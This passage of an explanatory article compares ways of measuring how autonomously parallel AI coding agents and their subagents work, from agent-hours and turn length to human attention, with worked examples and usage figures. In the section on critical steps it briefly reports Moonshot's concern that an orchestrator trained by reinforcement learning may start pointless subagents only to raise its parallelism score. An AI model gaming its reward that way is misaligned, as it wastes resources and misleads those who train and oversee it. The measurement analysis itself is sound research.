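# Counting the autonomy of AI agents that run in parallel or start subagents

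## How one person comes to have many agents running

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. The people who build, study and regulate them want to know how much agents do without supervision. They can time how long a single agent runs before it stops. But one person can now start several agents at once, and an agent can start others. The same hour of work can then be measured by elapsed time, the agents' total running time, the number of agents, the number of actions or the amount of human attention, and these measures can differ widely.

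### Agents, tool calls, turns and sessions

A plain chatbot answers each message, but an agent's model can instead generate a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command, editing a file or starting another agent. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model generates an answer with no further tool call. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. Each separately running instance counts as one agent, so two copies of the same model working on two tasks are two agents.

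The best-documented agents are coding agents, which write and change software. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls it sampled from customers who build on its models. Anthropic's coding agent is Claude Code, and its main counterpart is OpenAI's Codex.

A turn starts with a user's message and ends when the agent finishes, asks the user something or is interrupted by the user. A session is one continuing conversation between a user and an agent, made up of turns. OpenAI calls a session a thread in its Codex glossary. Agents and chatbots are hard to tell apart at the level of single turns. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Codex usage data, reports that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool in the week before June 11, 2026.

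A user can supervise an agent closely during a long turn. When Anthropic did its study, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action by hand, although many experienced users turned this off. Codex also accepts messages while the agent is working. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a manual for programmers, such a message can be added to the current turn instead of starting a new one, so a user can redirect the agent halfway through and the record will still show a single turn.

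### Sessions that the user starts

The simplest way to run many agents is to start them one by one. In Codex, each agent has its own thread and a largely independent workspace. A task may take minutes or hours, and as Johnston and colleagues point out, the user can give another agent a task without waiting for the first to finish. The user then checks the threads and intervenes when an agent needs clarification, review or correction.

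Claude Code users did the same thing, with a terminal window for each agent and what Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* calls an "overloaded mental ledger" of what to tackle next. The product now has a screen called agent view that lists the sessions together. The user starts a session by typing a task there and pressing Enter, and can start a second alongside it by typing another task. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* gives the example of a bug fix, a review of a proposed code change and an investigation of an unreliable test, all running while the user works in another window. Background agents like these run while the user does something else, and they keep running after the user closes the terminal.

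Each session has a row on the screen that shows the session's age and whether the agent is working, needs input or has finished. The age includes any time the agent spent waiting for the user to answer a question, so it is a poor guide to how long the agent worked. Subagents that a session starts do not get their own rows.

Most people outside the AI companies were not yet running agents in parallel in mid-2026. Johnston and colleagues measured the highest number of agents each Codex user ran at once during one week, counting turns in different threads as simultaneous if they overlapped by at least 30 seconds. Among users with business accounts, 67.4% never ran two at once, compared with 63.9% of users with personal accounts, and most of the rest in both groups peaked at two. Within OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one agent at a time, and nearly 28.6% reached five or more. These peaks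 can overstate how many agents people usually run, because one short overlap is enough to raise the figure for the week. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the models unusually well, so Johnston and colleagues present them as a glimpse of possible future use, not as a typical workforce.

### Subagents that an orchestrator starts

A user can also end up with many agents from a single request, because one agent can start others to do parts of its task. The agent that hands out the parts is called an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are called subagents. By March 2026, most of the major coding agents supported subagents, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

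One reason to use subagents is to limit what builds up in the model's context, the text it can take into account at any moment. Search results, test logs and error messages accumulate there during a long task, and OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that this can make a session less reliable. A subagent keeps that material in its own context and returns a summary. Subagents can also save time when parts of the task do not depend on each other.

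In Claude Code, going by the manual that Anthropic maintains for it, the process has four steps:

1. The orchestrator issues a tool call. The tool is named Agent, and the call carries a prompt in which the orchestrator's model describes the task. A user can insist on a particular subagent by name, but the model still writes the prompt.
2. Claude Code starts a new instance with a fresh context. This holds the subagent's standing instructions, the prompt and usually the project's own instruction files. The user's conversation with the orchestrator is absent, and so are the files that the orchestrator has already read. (There is an exception called a fork, a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation.)
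3. The subagent runs its own loop and makes its own tool calls. It can start subagents too, by default down to three layers below the main conversation.
4. The subagent's final report goes back to the orchestrator. Everything else stays in a separate transcript.

The main conversation now starts subagents in the background by default, and their reports arrive as automatic notifications in a later turn. The orchestrator therefore need not wait for them and can end its turn while they are still working. It can instead run them in the foreground and wait for each report before it continues, but in an ordinary interactive session the user has to change a setting to allow this. When many subagents are running in Codex, by contrast, it waits for all the requested results and then gives the user one consolidated response, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

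The user sees little of this. In the Claude Code transcript, a subagent appears as one line with its name and a few words about its task. A panel below the input box lists the running subagents and shows the deeper layers as a tree. When a subagent finishes successfully, its row disappears immediately, and about 30 seconds later it drops off the task list too. The user can open a subagent's transcript and message the subagent directly, but doesn't have to. The user mainly has to get involved when a background subagent reaches an action that needs approval. The request then appears in the main session under the subagent's name, and the user has to decide whether to allow an action by an agent whose instructions another model wrote.

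Claude Code by default lets a session run 20 subagents at once, and it doesn't limit how many a session may start in total. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a single command that has Claude split one large change among 5 to 30 subagents. Claude Code's model also delegates without being asked when a task matches the description of an available subagent. According to its earlier documentation, Codex used subagents only when the user explicitly requested them, but OpenAI now offers a setting called Ultra at which ChatGPT may delegate without being asked.

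Some arrangements fall in between. In what Anthropic calls agent teams, a lead session starts the other agents and assigns their work, but the user can talk to any of them directly. Sometimes an ordinary program coordinates the agents. *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes an experiment in which 16 Claude agents used about 2,000 sessions over two weeks to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Simple scripts ran the whole operation, and no model scheduled the steps.

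The same slides contrast a person running several sessions with a coordinator, a difference that matters for measurement. The person moves attention from one session to the next, so their pace limits how fast new work begins. A coordinator can launch all ready tasks at once, regardless of the person's pace.

### Why run length was once enough

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code runs without human involvement by timing turns. This suited the agents of a year earlier, many of which, even among the most sophisticated, consisted of a single conversational thread. When one agent runs in one thread, the clock time between start and stop is also the agent's total running time and, apart from approvals and mid-turn messages, roughly how long the person left it alone, so a single number could represent all three.

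Subagents can shorten a turn without reducing the work done in it. Suppose a task includes four searches of 20 minutes each. One agent doing them in a row needs 80 minutes, while four subagents working in parallel need 20. The turn is an hour shorter, although the agents have done the same searches and no person has done any more work. Anthropic's study calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy and lists subagents and faster models among the things that tend to shorten turns. More ambitious tasks tend to lengthen them, and the measured duration reflects the net effect. Turns could therefore get shorter even as agents do more work on their own.

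Background subagents make measurement harder still, because the orchestrator's turn may end, and the timing with it, while the subagents are still working. Separate sessions each have their own run length, but a list of those lengths doesn't show whether the runs overlapped or came one after another. A person closely reading the output of one session is also leaving the others unattended.

### An hour with two sessions and four subagents

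An invented example shows how far the figures can diverge. A person gives coding agents two unrelated jobs. In session A, an agent has to find out why a website loads slowly and fix it. In session B, another agent has to write the user guide for a different program. The person has typed both requests by minute 0.

| Minutes | Session A | A's four subagents | Session B | The person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
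| 0–10 | working | not yet started | working | away |
| 10–30 | waiting for subagents | all four working | working | away |
| 30–42 | working | finished | finished | reading B's result |
| 42–60 | working | finished | finished | away |

Session A runs from minute 0 to minute 60 in a single turn. At minute 10 its agent makes four tool calls at once, and each starts a subagent that spends 20 minutes examining one part of the website's code. The agent waits for all four reports, as Codex does and as Claude Code does with foreground subagents, and resumes at minute 30. Session B runs from minute 0 to minute 30. The person reads B's result from minute 30 to minute 42 and gives no attention to any agent at any other time in the hour.

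The agent in session A makes 4 calls that start subagents and 10 ordinary tool calls. Each subagent makes 15 ordinary calls, and the agent in session B makes 20.

There are at least three ways to measure how much unsupervised work took place. The first adds up the running time of every agent, since each worked without a person's direction. The second times the longest run that no person interrupted, on the view that what matters is how long the system can keep going without help. The third measures how much attention the person gave, and treats the agents' work as unsupervised to the extent that nobody was looking at it. For this hour, the raw figures range from 12 minutes of attention to nearly three hours of running time, and the upper figure depends on whether the 20 minutes that session A spent waiting count as work.

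## The case for adding up agents' running time

Five people who each work for an hour put in five hours of labour, whether they work at the same time or in shifts. Agents' running time can be added up in the same way, so five agents that each run for an hour add five agent-hours to the total, even if they run in parallel. On this view, an agent's work is delegated labour, so it makes sense to measure it the way employers measure labour.

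Most figures of this kind come from OpenAI, which describes agents in similar terms. Its post *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which accompanied the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues, refers to a rapidly growing amount of "agentic labor" inside the company. In the study, Johnston and colleagues argue that people use Codex mainly to get concrete work done, such as repairing a program or drafting a document, and less for advice. They expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as this kind of use spreads, and they suggest that future research may need to track running time and concurrency, among other things.

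### Why agent-hours suit parallel work

The sum of agents' running times stays nearly the same when they split a task. In the earlier example of four 20-minute searches, the total is 80 agent-minutes whether one agent does them in a row or four subagents do them at once.

The match is less exact in practice. A subagent with a fresh context may have to reread files that its orchestrator has read. OpenAI also warns that several agents editing code at once can create conflicts and extra coordination. Splitting a task can therefore add agent-hours without adding results.

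Agent-hours also add up across people, which elapsed time doesn't. If two colleagues each keep one agent running from nine to five, the total is 16 agent-hours. The elapsed time is only eight hours, the same as for either of them alone, because it counts each hour once however many agents run. In a company with thousands of staff, at least one agent is probably running at every moment of the day. The company's elapsed time would then stay at 24 hours a day even as its staff delegated more and its agent-hours rose.

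Safety is another reason to add up running time. An agent can make a harmful mistake in any hour that it runs, so ten agents running for an hour have roughly ten times as many opportunities to make one as a single agent does. Aviation statisticians add together the flight hours of all aircraft and count accidents per hour for much the same reason. A company also needs the total to know how much agent activity it has to monitor.

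The comparison with human labour is weaker in one respect. Employers pay for every hour their staff work, so they have a reason not to waste any. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and pay nothing to leave an agent running on something trivial.

### The ratio and the average

A large company will have more agent-hours than a small one simply because it has more staff. Dividing by the hours that people worked corrects for this:

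agent-hours ratio = total agent-hours ÷ human hours worked

A ratio of 1 means that agents ran for as many hours as people worked. The ratio is the same whether both quantities are measured in hours or in eight-hour workdays.

Dividing the same total by elapsed time gives the average concurrency:

average concurrency = total agent-hours ÷ elapsed time

Total agent-hours can be calculated by splitting the elapsed time into stretches during which the number of running agents stays constant, multiplying each stretch's length by that number, and adding the results. For example, five agents running for 20 minutes add 100 agent-minutes. Dividing the total by the elapsed time gives the time-weighted average number of agents running. If n(t) is the number of agents running at time t and T is the elapsed time, the total is ∫ n(t) dt and the average is that integral divided by T. Peak concurrency is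 the largest value of n(t).

In the worked example, with session A, its four subagents and session B, the hour divides into three stretches:

| Minutes | Which agents were running | Number | Agent-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | A and B | 2 | 20 |
| 10–30 | B and the four subagents | 5 | 100 |
| 30–60 | A | 1 | 30 |
| Whole hour | | | 150 |

The total is 150 agent-minutes, or 2.5 agent-hours. At least one agent was running at every point in the hour, so the average concurrency is also 2.5, and the peak is 5. The table leaves out the 20 minutes that A's agent spent waiting for its subagents. Including that time would raise the total to 170 agent-minutes and the peak to 6.

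Counting only the sessions the person started would give smaller figures. Session A's turn lasted 60 minutes, including the wait, and session B's lasted 30, which gives 1.5 agent-hours, an average concurrency of 1.5 and a peak of 2. Anyone comparing two published figures therefore needs to know whether each one includes subagents.

Only one agent was running for half of the hour, which neither the average nor the peak shows. The peak of 5 lasted 20 minutes, but it would still have been 5 if the subagents had all finished within a minute.

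If the person worked for the whole hour, mostly on other things, the ratio of agent-hours to hours of human work is 2.5 with subagents and 1.5 without. Nobody was watching the agents, so all of the agent-hours were unsupervised. But the ratio would have been the same if the person had watched all of session A, because supervised and unsupervised agent-hours count equally.

The ratio can also differ a lot from the average concurrency. The two are connected as follows:

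agent-hours ratio = average concurrency × (elapsed time ÷ human hours worked)

Someone who works for eight hours has a ratio of 3 whether they run one agent for 24 hours or three agents at once for only those eight hours.

### Running time among Codex users

Johnston and colleagues added up running time for Codex users in the first half of 2026. Because a turn can contain long pauses, they counted only some of the time within it. They included the time between each request that Codex sent to the model and the model's response, as well as gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses, since a command may still be running. They excluded longer gaps, which often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for the user. Each user's daily total covers all the turns the user started that day. Overlapping turns count in full, so one person's total can exceed 24 hours.

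The 30-minute limit probably counts some idle time and excludes some working time. If an agent waits 25 minutes for its user to answer a question, those minutes count as running time. If it starts a set of software tests that takes 45 minutes, those minutes are excluded, even though the task is still progressing. Session A's 20-minute wait in the worked example is under the limit, so it counts.

Among OpenAI employees who used Codex on June 11, 2026, the median user had turns running for a total of 2.5 hours, or about 0.3 of an agent-workday. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, or nearly nine agent-workdays and 28 times the median.

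Dividing 71 hours by 24 gives an average of about three agents running around the clock. If these users' agents ran for only 12 hours a day, the average during those hours was nearer six. Both figures are approximate because a turn counts entirely towards the day it starts, even if most of it runs after midnight.

Running time at the 99th percentile had risen by nearly 88% since April 7, which implies that it was about 38 hours a day then. The heaviest users gained the most hours during the study, but running time grew by a larger percentage at lower percentiles, so the increase was not confined to a few enthusiasts. Outside OpenAI, running time was much lower, and the typical user still ran Codex only occasionally. The 99th percentile there rose by about 25% among users with business accounts and about 50% among those with personal accounts.

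The running times help show how long the study's weekly concurrency peaks, given earlier, could have lasted. Someone with the median 2.5 hours of running time in a day could have run five agents at once for at most half an hour, and only if they used Codex for nothing else that day.

The running times exclude non-interactive turns, such as those run by a batch script, and this is the most serious omission for anyone interested in unsupervised work. If a company's script starts an agent every night to look for faults in the day's code, nobody needs to be present, and the agent may well get less supervision than one that a person is talking to. The script-run compiler experiment described earlier was work of this kind. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of how people work with Codex, but Johnston and colleagues don't report how many hours it removes.

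The study never mentions subagents, so it is also unclear whether its figures include them. The concurrency rule compares turns in different threads, and OpenAI's documentation describes each agent in a subagent workflow as having its own thread, so the rule, read literally, includes subagents. But the running-time rule covers the turns that users "initiate", which would literally exclude a subagent's turns because the orchestrator initiates them. Codex at that time started subagents only when the user asked for them, so whether they were counted matters less for most users. Heavy users probably asked for them most often, so any undercount is likely to be largest at the 99th percentile.

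### When agent-hours passed human hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August, with a workday set at eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the total of human labour, so the ratio more than tripled within a few months.

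eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. It adds that this doesn't mean a single agent did more than three days of research in a day. Nor does it mean that each researcher usually had three agents running. If the agents ran only during the researchers' eight hours, there were 3.1 of them per person on average. If they ran evenly around the clock, there was barely more than one. OpenAI doesn't give the elapsed time that would show which of these is closer to the truth.

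The ratio is a total for the whole organisation, and a minority of researchers probably account for much of it. OpenAI reports that the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of model computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If running time is anywhere near as uneven as spending, the typical researcher's ratio was well below 3.1.

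Several details of the calculation could change the figure. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects. Its usage data cover most but not all of the agents' activity, so 3.1 is more likely to be too low than too high. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it counted the human hours. If it assumed eight hours a day for people who work ten, the ratio for actual hours would be about 2.5.

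The biggest uncertainty is again about subagents. The same report has a chart of how many researchers run several agents at once, and OpenAI states that its daily peaks include both the agents that users start directly and the subagents those agents create. OpenAI doesn't say whether the running time behind the 3.1 ratio also includes subagents. eWeek reports that it does, citing another outlet, MLQ. That may be correct, but OpenAI's text doesn't confirm it, and the claim could have come from the note on the chart. In the worked example, counting subagents raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.5.

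People also stepped in during many of these hours. OpenAI examined the tasks that researchers gave to agents and estimated how long each would have taken a person. In the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. The report doesn't split the running time into hours before, after or without an intervention.

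The figure soon appeared in discussions of productivity. Fortune (2026) quoted it in a story on how AI was speeding up OpenAI's research, and OpenAI's *The work now within reach* repeated it while arguing that more work becomes worth doing as models improve. But agent-hours are an input, so a ratio of 3.1 doesn't establish how much the agents got done.

### The autumn figures, and other things to add up

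OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), daily running time had increased elevenfold to an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. That is 45.6 agent-hours a day, or almost two agents running around the clock for each researcher. The increase implies that running time started at about half an agent-workday, or roughly four hours.

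The August figure of 3.1 and the figure of 5.7 from about two months later are not directly comparable, because the first is per workday of human labour and the second is per researcher per day. If the daily average includes weekends, when agents can run but few people work, the ratio to human workdays would be higher than 5.7. If it includes only the days on which a researcher used agents, the ratio would be lower. Running time almost certainly rose, but these two figures are not enough to tell by how much.

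The Rundown AI also reports that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. This average is better evidence of a habit than the highest peak in a week, because one unusual afternoon affects it less. But each day's peak may have been brief. If the figure includes subagents, as the September chart did, a user can reach four with a single request. The person in the worked example started only two sessions and would have a peak of five.

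OpenAI's figures for the cost of usage are easier to compare, since both are daily medians at list prices. The Rundown AI puts the median researcher's usage in October at $2,400 a day, about four times the mid-August figure. This fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Agent-hours may not have grown at the same pace, because the amount of computation in an agent-hour and the price of that computation can both change.

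An agent-hour measures only running time. A model that works twice as fast can finish the same task in half the agent-hours, so the total can fall while agents do just as much work. Labour statisticians have a similar problem, since an hour of a surgeon's work and an hour of a trainee's both count as one hour. They sometimes adjust for this by weighting hours by pay. Valuing agents' usage at list prices is a similar adjustment, but a price cut would then look like a fall in activity.

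Counting tokens, the small units of text that models read and generate, avoids both the speed and price problems. OpenAI found that the median member of its research staff generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. But that count includes both ChatGPT and Codex, and part of the growth came from people moving from one to the other.

Anthropic has published an index that, as The Rundown AI describes it, weights each task in the company's AI research and development by how long a person would work on it, rather than by how long agents run. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Faster models and extra subagents don't change a task's weight, but someone has to estimate the human working time and judge who led, and Anthropic relies partly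 on ratings that Claude generates. Agent-hours, by contrast, come from ordinary software logs, once the people counting have decided which agents to include and which pauses to leave out.

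## The case for timing the longest uninterrupted run

The length of a run doesn't depend on how many agents took part in it. This is an advantage for supervision, because people react in clock time.

The longest uninterrupted run shows how long an agent can build on a mistake before a person sees the result, no matter how many agents are running. An agent that misreads its instructions in the first minute of an hour-long run can build on the mistake for 59 minutes. Total running time doesn't capture this. Sixty agent-minutes could be one agent working alone for an hour or twelve agents working side by side for five minutes each, and the person can correct a mistake much sooner with the twelve.

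Run length is also a rough sign of what a system can do. An agent that runs for an hour without help usually has to notice and fix some of its own errors. Thirty agents that each stop after two minutes also total an hour, but they can do so without correcting any errors.

### How Anthropic timed turns

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. Anthropic timed each turn in an interactive session from when Claude started working until it stopped.

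The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. Anthropic attributes this stability to the product's rapid growth, since new users tend to give the agent less freedom.

The change was among the longest turns. Anthropic tracked the seven-day average of the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that users' growing trust in the agent, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product probably also contributed.

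The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work. It also notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which could lower the figure without anyone changing how they work. Suppose 1,000 turns out of a million last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers add another million turns, all of them short, the top 0.1% now contains 2,000 turns, and the 99.9th percentile drops to the length of roughly the 2,000th-longest turn.

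METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic compares this estimate with its own figure for the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which was about 42 minutes. It says the two are not directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that people give agents less latitude than the models could handle. The comparison is weak support for that, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

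### Later figures

Anthropic's next large study of Claude Code, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a different measure, the number of actions each prompt set off. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports an average of around 10 actions per prompt, with some prompts setting off over 100. Anthropic describes this count as a complement to its earlier timings. It can't replace them, because ten actions may take a few seconds or an hour.

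Two newer sets of timings come from outside the company. Jellyfish Research is the research arm of a firm that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Its report *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code data from the firm's customers in spring 2026. *TraceLab* (2026) describes a collection of session logs from Claude Code and Codex that University of Washington researchers analysed. The timings are on their SyFI TraceLab website.

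| Length of a turn | Anthropic | Jellyfish Research | SyFI TraceLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | about 45 seconds | 1 minute | 26 seconds |
| 90th percentile | – | – | 5.5 minutes |
| 95th percentile | – | 8 minutes | – |
| 99th percentile | – | 27 minutes | 37.1 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile | over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | 94 minutes | – |

All three show very short typical turns and a small number of very long ones. Jellyfish's 94 minutes is about twice Anthropic's highest figure, but the two cover different users and use different methods, so the gap doesn't show that the longest turns doubled in a few months. Jellyfish's customers are companies, while Anthropic included everyone who used the product interactively. Jellyfish also counts in whole minutes, from the first active minute after the user's input to the last one before the next input, including idle gaps. The shortest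 turn it can record is one minute, which is also its median.

Jellyfish also found a pattern that Anthropic had not seen. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed around 70 to 100 minutes, while Opus 4.7's rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using it and then settled near 90. Jellyfish suggests that users explore what a new model can do before their habits stabilise. The spike could also occur because the first people to try a model have the longest tasks.

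Some of the longest runs contained little work. Jellyfish examined a small sample and found one agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Another was running a scheduled job every ten minutes without producing anything. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app, one at a time, in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, or just under four hours. The agents spent the rest waiting, for example for tests to finish or for a new message.

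Waiting is also common in ordinary turns. In the Washington data, tools ran for 61.0% of the time within turns and the model generated text for 37.7%, which limits how far a faster model can shorten a turn. Anthropic's study mentions a setting that makes Claude Opus 4.6 generate output 2.5 times faster. With the Washington proportions, that would cut the average turn by about 23%, because the tools would take as long as before.

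### Work and critical path

Subagents can shorten a turn much more. Computer scientists have a way to work out how much, because they face the same question when they split a program among several processors. They use two quantities:

- The **work**, T₁, is the time one processor would need to do everything.
- The **critical path**, T∞, is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. It is the time the program would take with unlimited processors.

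The ratio T₁/T∞ is called the parallelism, and it is the largest speed-up that any number of processors could give.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. It represents a task as a graph in which each point is one piece of work by an agent, and an arrow leads from one piece to another that uses its output. The longest path through the graph sets the elapsed time, so speeding up work off this path doesn't finish the task sooner, but costs add up over every piece of work.

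In session A of the worked example, the agent works alone for 10 minutes, four subagents work for 20 minutes each, and the agent then works alone for another 30 minutes.

T₁ = 10 + (4 × 20) + 30 = 120 minutes

T∞ = 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 minutes

T₁/T∞ = 2

The turn lasts 60 minutes, the length of the critical path. If the subagents had run one after another, it would have lasted 120. Running the same delegated work in parallel therefore halves the measured time, which is the reason for Anthropic's caution about subagents.

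The elapsed time also depends on how many agents the product allows at once. If at most p agents can run, and none sits idle while there is work ready for it, the elapsed time Tₚ satisfies

max(T₁/p, T∞) ≤ Tₚ ≤ T∞ + (T₁ − T∞)/p

With a limit of two subagents at a time, session A would take 80 minutes, because the subagents would run in two pairs. A company that raised this limit would shorten its users' turns, and someone looking only at turn length might conclude that its agents had become less autonomous.

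### Critical steps

Tool calls also have a critical path. Session A's agent makes its 10 ordinary calls one after another, and each subagent makes its 15 the same way. The agent also makes four simultaneous calls to start the subagents, which add only one link to the chain. The longest chain is therefore 10 + 1 + 15 = 26 calls, out of 74.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, uses a count like this to train an orchestrator. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), divides a task into stages. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that run in parallel. The stage lasts until the slowest subagent finishes, so the formula is

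critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number subagent i takes. Session A has ten stages of one step and one stage of 1 + 15 steps, which again makes 26. If the agent had started its subagents one at a time, the session would have had four stages of 16 steps instead of one, for a total of 74.

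Moonshot chose this measure because it wanted the orchestrator to save time. It trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The orchestrator could learn to do everything itself even when it could delegate, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Or it could learn to start many subagents without dividing the task usefully, just to raise its score for parallelism, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. A limit on critical steps lets the orchestrator start extra subagents, but they help only if they shorten the longest branch. Kimi's announcement of the model reports that, on broad searches, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as Kimi's parallel agents to reach the same performance, and took up to 4.5 times as long.

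Other researchers have adopted the measure. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models delegate to subagents, averages critical steps over the tasks that the agents complete successfully. For an agent working alone, the number of critical steps equals the total number of steps, so the same scale can be used for single agents and groups.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, goes further and credits critical steps with distinguishing real parallel progress from padding and with penalising false parallelism. "Penalising" is too strong, because the formula doesn't reward pointless parallel work but doesn't subtract anything for it either. If session A's agent started a fifth subagent alongside the others, and the fifth made 15 pointless calls, the total would still be 26. Moonshot discourages spurious parallelism with a separate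 reward for subtasks that subagents complete.

Critical steps have two weaknesses as a substitute for clock time. First, steps vary a lot in length. In the Washington data, the model's part of a step took a median of 4.6 seconds but 1.4 minutes at the 99th percentile, and tools could take even longer. Second, the formula works only if the orchestrator waits for its subagents. When Claude Code runs subagents in the background, the orchestrator can keep working, so adding its steps to theirs would overstate the chain's length.

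### How much can happen in an hour

Running the subagents in parallel halves session A's turn, and the shorter time reflects a real improvement in how soon people can react to a mistake. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a mistake in any minute it works, and nobody notices until the turn ends. A mistake then goes unnoticed for an average of 35 minutes if the subagents run in parallel, compared with 60 minutes if they run one after another. The expected number of mistakes is the same, because the agents do 120 minutes of work either way.

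The measure fails when agents do more work in the same time. If session A's agent had started eight subagents of the same kind, the turn would still have lasted an hour:

| | Four subagents, one after another | Four in parallel | Eight in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Critical steps | 74 | 26 | 26 |
| Total work | 120 agent-minutes | 120 agent-minutes | 200 agent-minutes |
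| Total tool calls | 74 | 74 | 138 |
| Average time before a mistake comes to light | 60 minutes | 35 minutes | 37 minutes |

Going from four parallel subagents to eight increases the work and, on the same assumption, the expected number of mistakes by two thirds, but it doesn't change turn length or critical steps.

Real systems can do far more work in one run. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a later version that can direct up to 300 subagents through 4,000 steps, while the main agent takes 15 steps. If the subagents' steps were spread evenly over one parallel group, there would be only about 30 critical steps. rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used about two thirds of the tokens, but a lone agent working for the same 23 hours would have had the same turn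 length. The user also may not know the number of agents in advance, because in an agent swarm, as *SwarmBench* (2026) defines it, the orchestrator creates subagents as the task proceeds.

Turn length is also an imperfect guide to when a person will react. Someone watching an agent can stop it at any point, and Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. But a person who is away may not see the result until long after the turn ends. On SyFI TraceLab, the median gap between the last recorded event in a session and the user's next message was about 86 seconds, more than three times as long as the median turn. One gap in ten lasted more than about 15 minutes, and one in a hundred more than about 11 hours. A faulty program that the agent has already deployed can keep causing trouble during these gaps, even though the idle agent makes no new mistakes.

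Timing a run by the clock avoids the common error of counting the same time twice. Adding up running times can count a subagent's 20 minutes once in its own record and again as part of its parent's turn, but overlapping work doesn't lengthen an interval on the clock. If background subagents outlast the orchestrator's turn, the timing should continue until the last of them stops.

People who favour run length can accept that it doesn't measure the amount of activity and report total work next to it. For session A, run length would be 60 minutes and total work 120 agent-minutes. With eight subagents, run length would still be 60 minutes, but total work would rise to 200 agent-minutes. Run length shows how long a mistake could go uncorrected, and total work shows how many opportunities there were to make one.

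Anthropic now publishes figures for both agents' working hours and turn lengths, but for different groups of users. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. That ratio could come from agents that stop every few minutes for instructions or from agents that run all night. The turn lengths from February don't show which, because they cover all interactive users of Claude Code and are months older.

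## The case for measuring the person's attention

A third view holds that an agent is autonomous to the extent that it gets work done without using a person's attention, so any measure of autonomy has to include the person's time. Agent-hours and run length are the same whether someone watches an agent work for an hour or goes to lunch, but the person is free to do something else only in the second case.

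Attention also limits how many agents are worth running. A company can start another copy of a model in seconds, but the user's attention doesn't grow to match. The programmer Addy Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares the user to a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. All the agents can run at once, but work that needs a real understanding of the program's design has to wait for the person. Osmani cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science under which the part of a job that can't run in parallel limits how much faster the whole job can get. If that part takes a fifth of the total time, adding agents can make the job at most five times faster.

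The measures themselves come from research in the early 2000s on how one operator could control several robots.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, argued that people want robots as effective servants and have little use for autonomy for its own sake. They looked for ways to measure how far a robot stretches its user's attention, and built them from two quantities:

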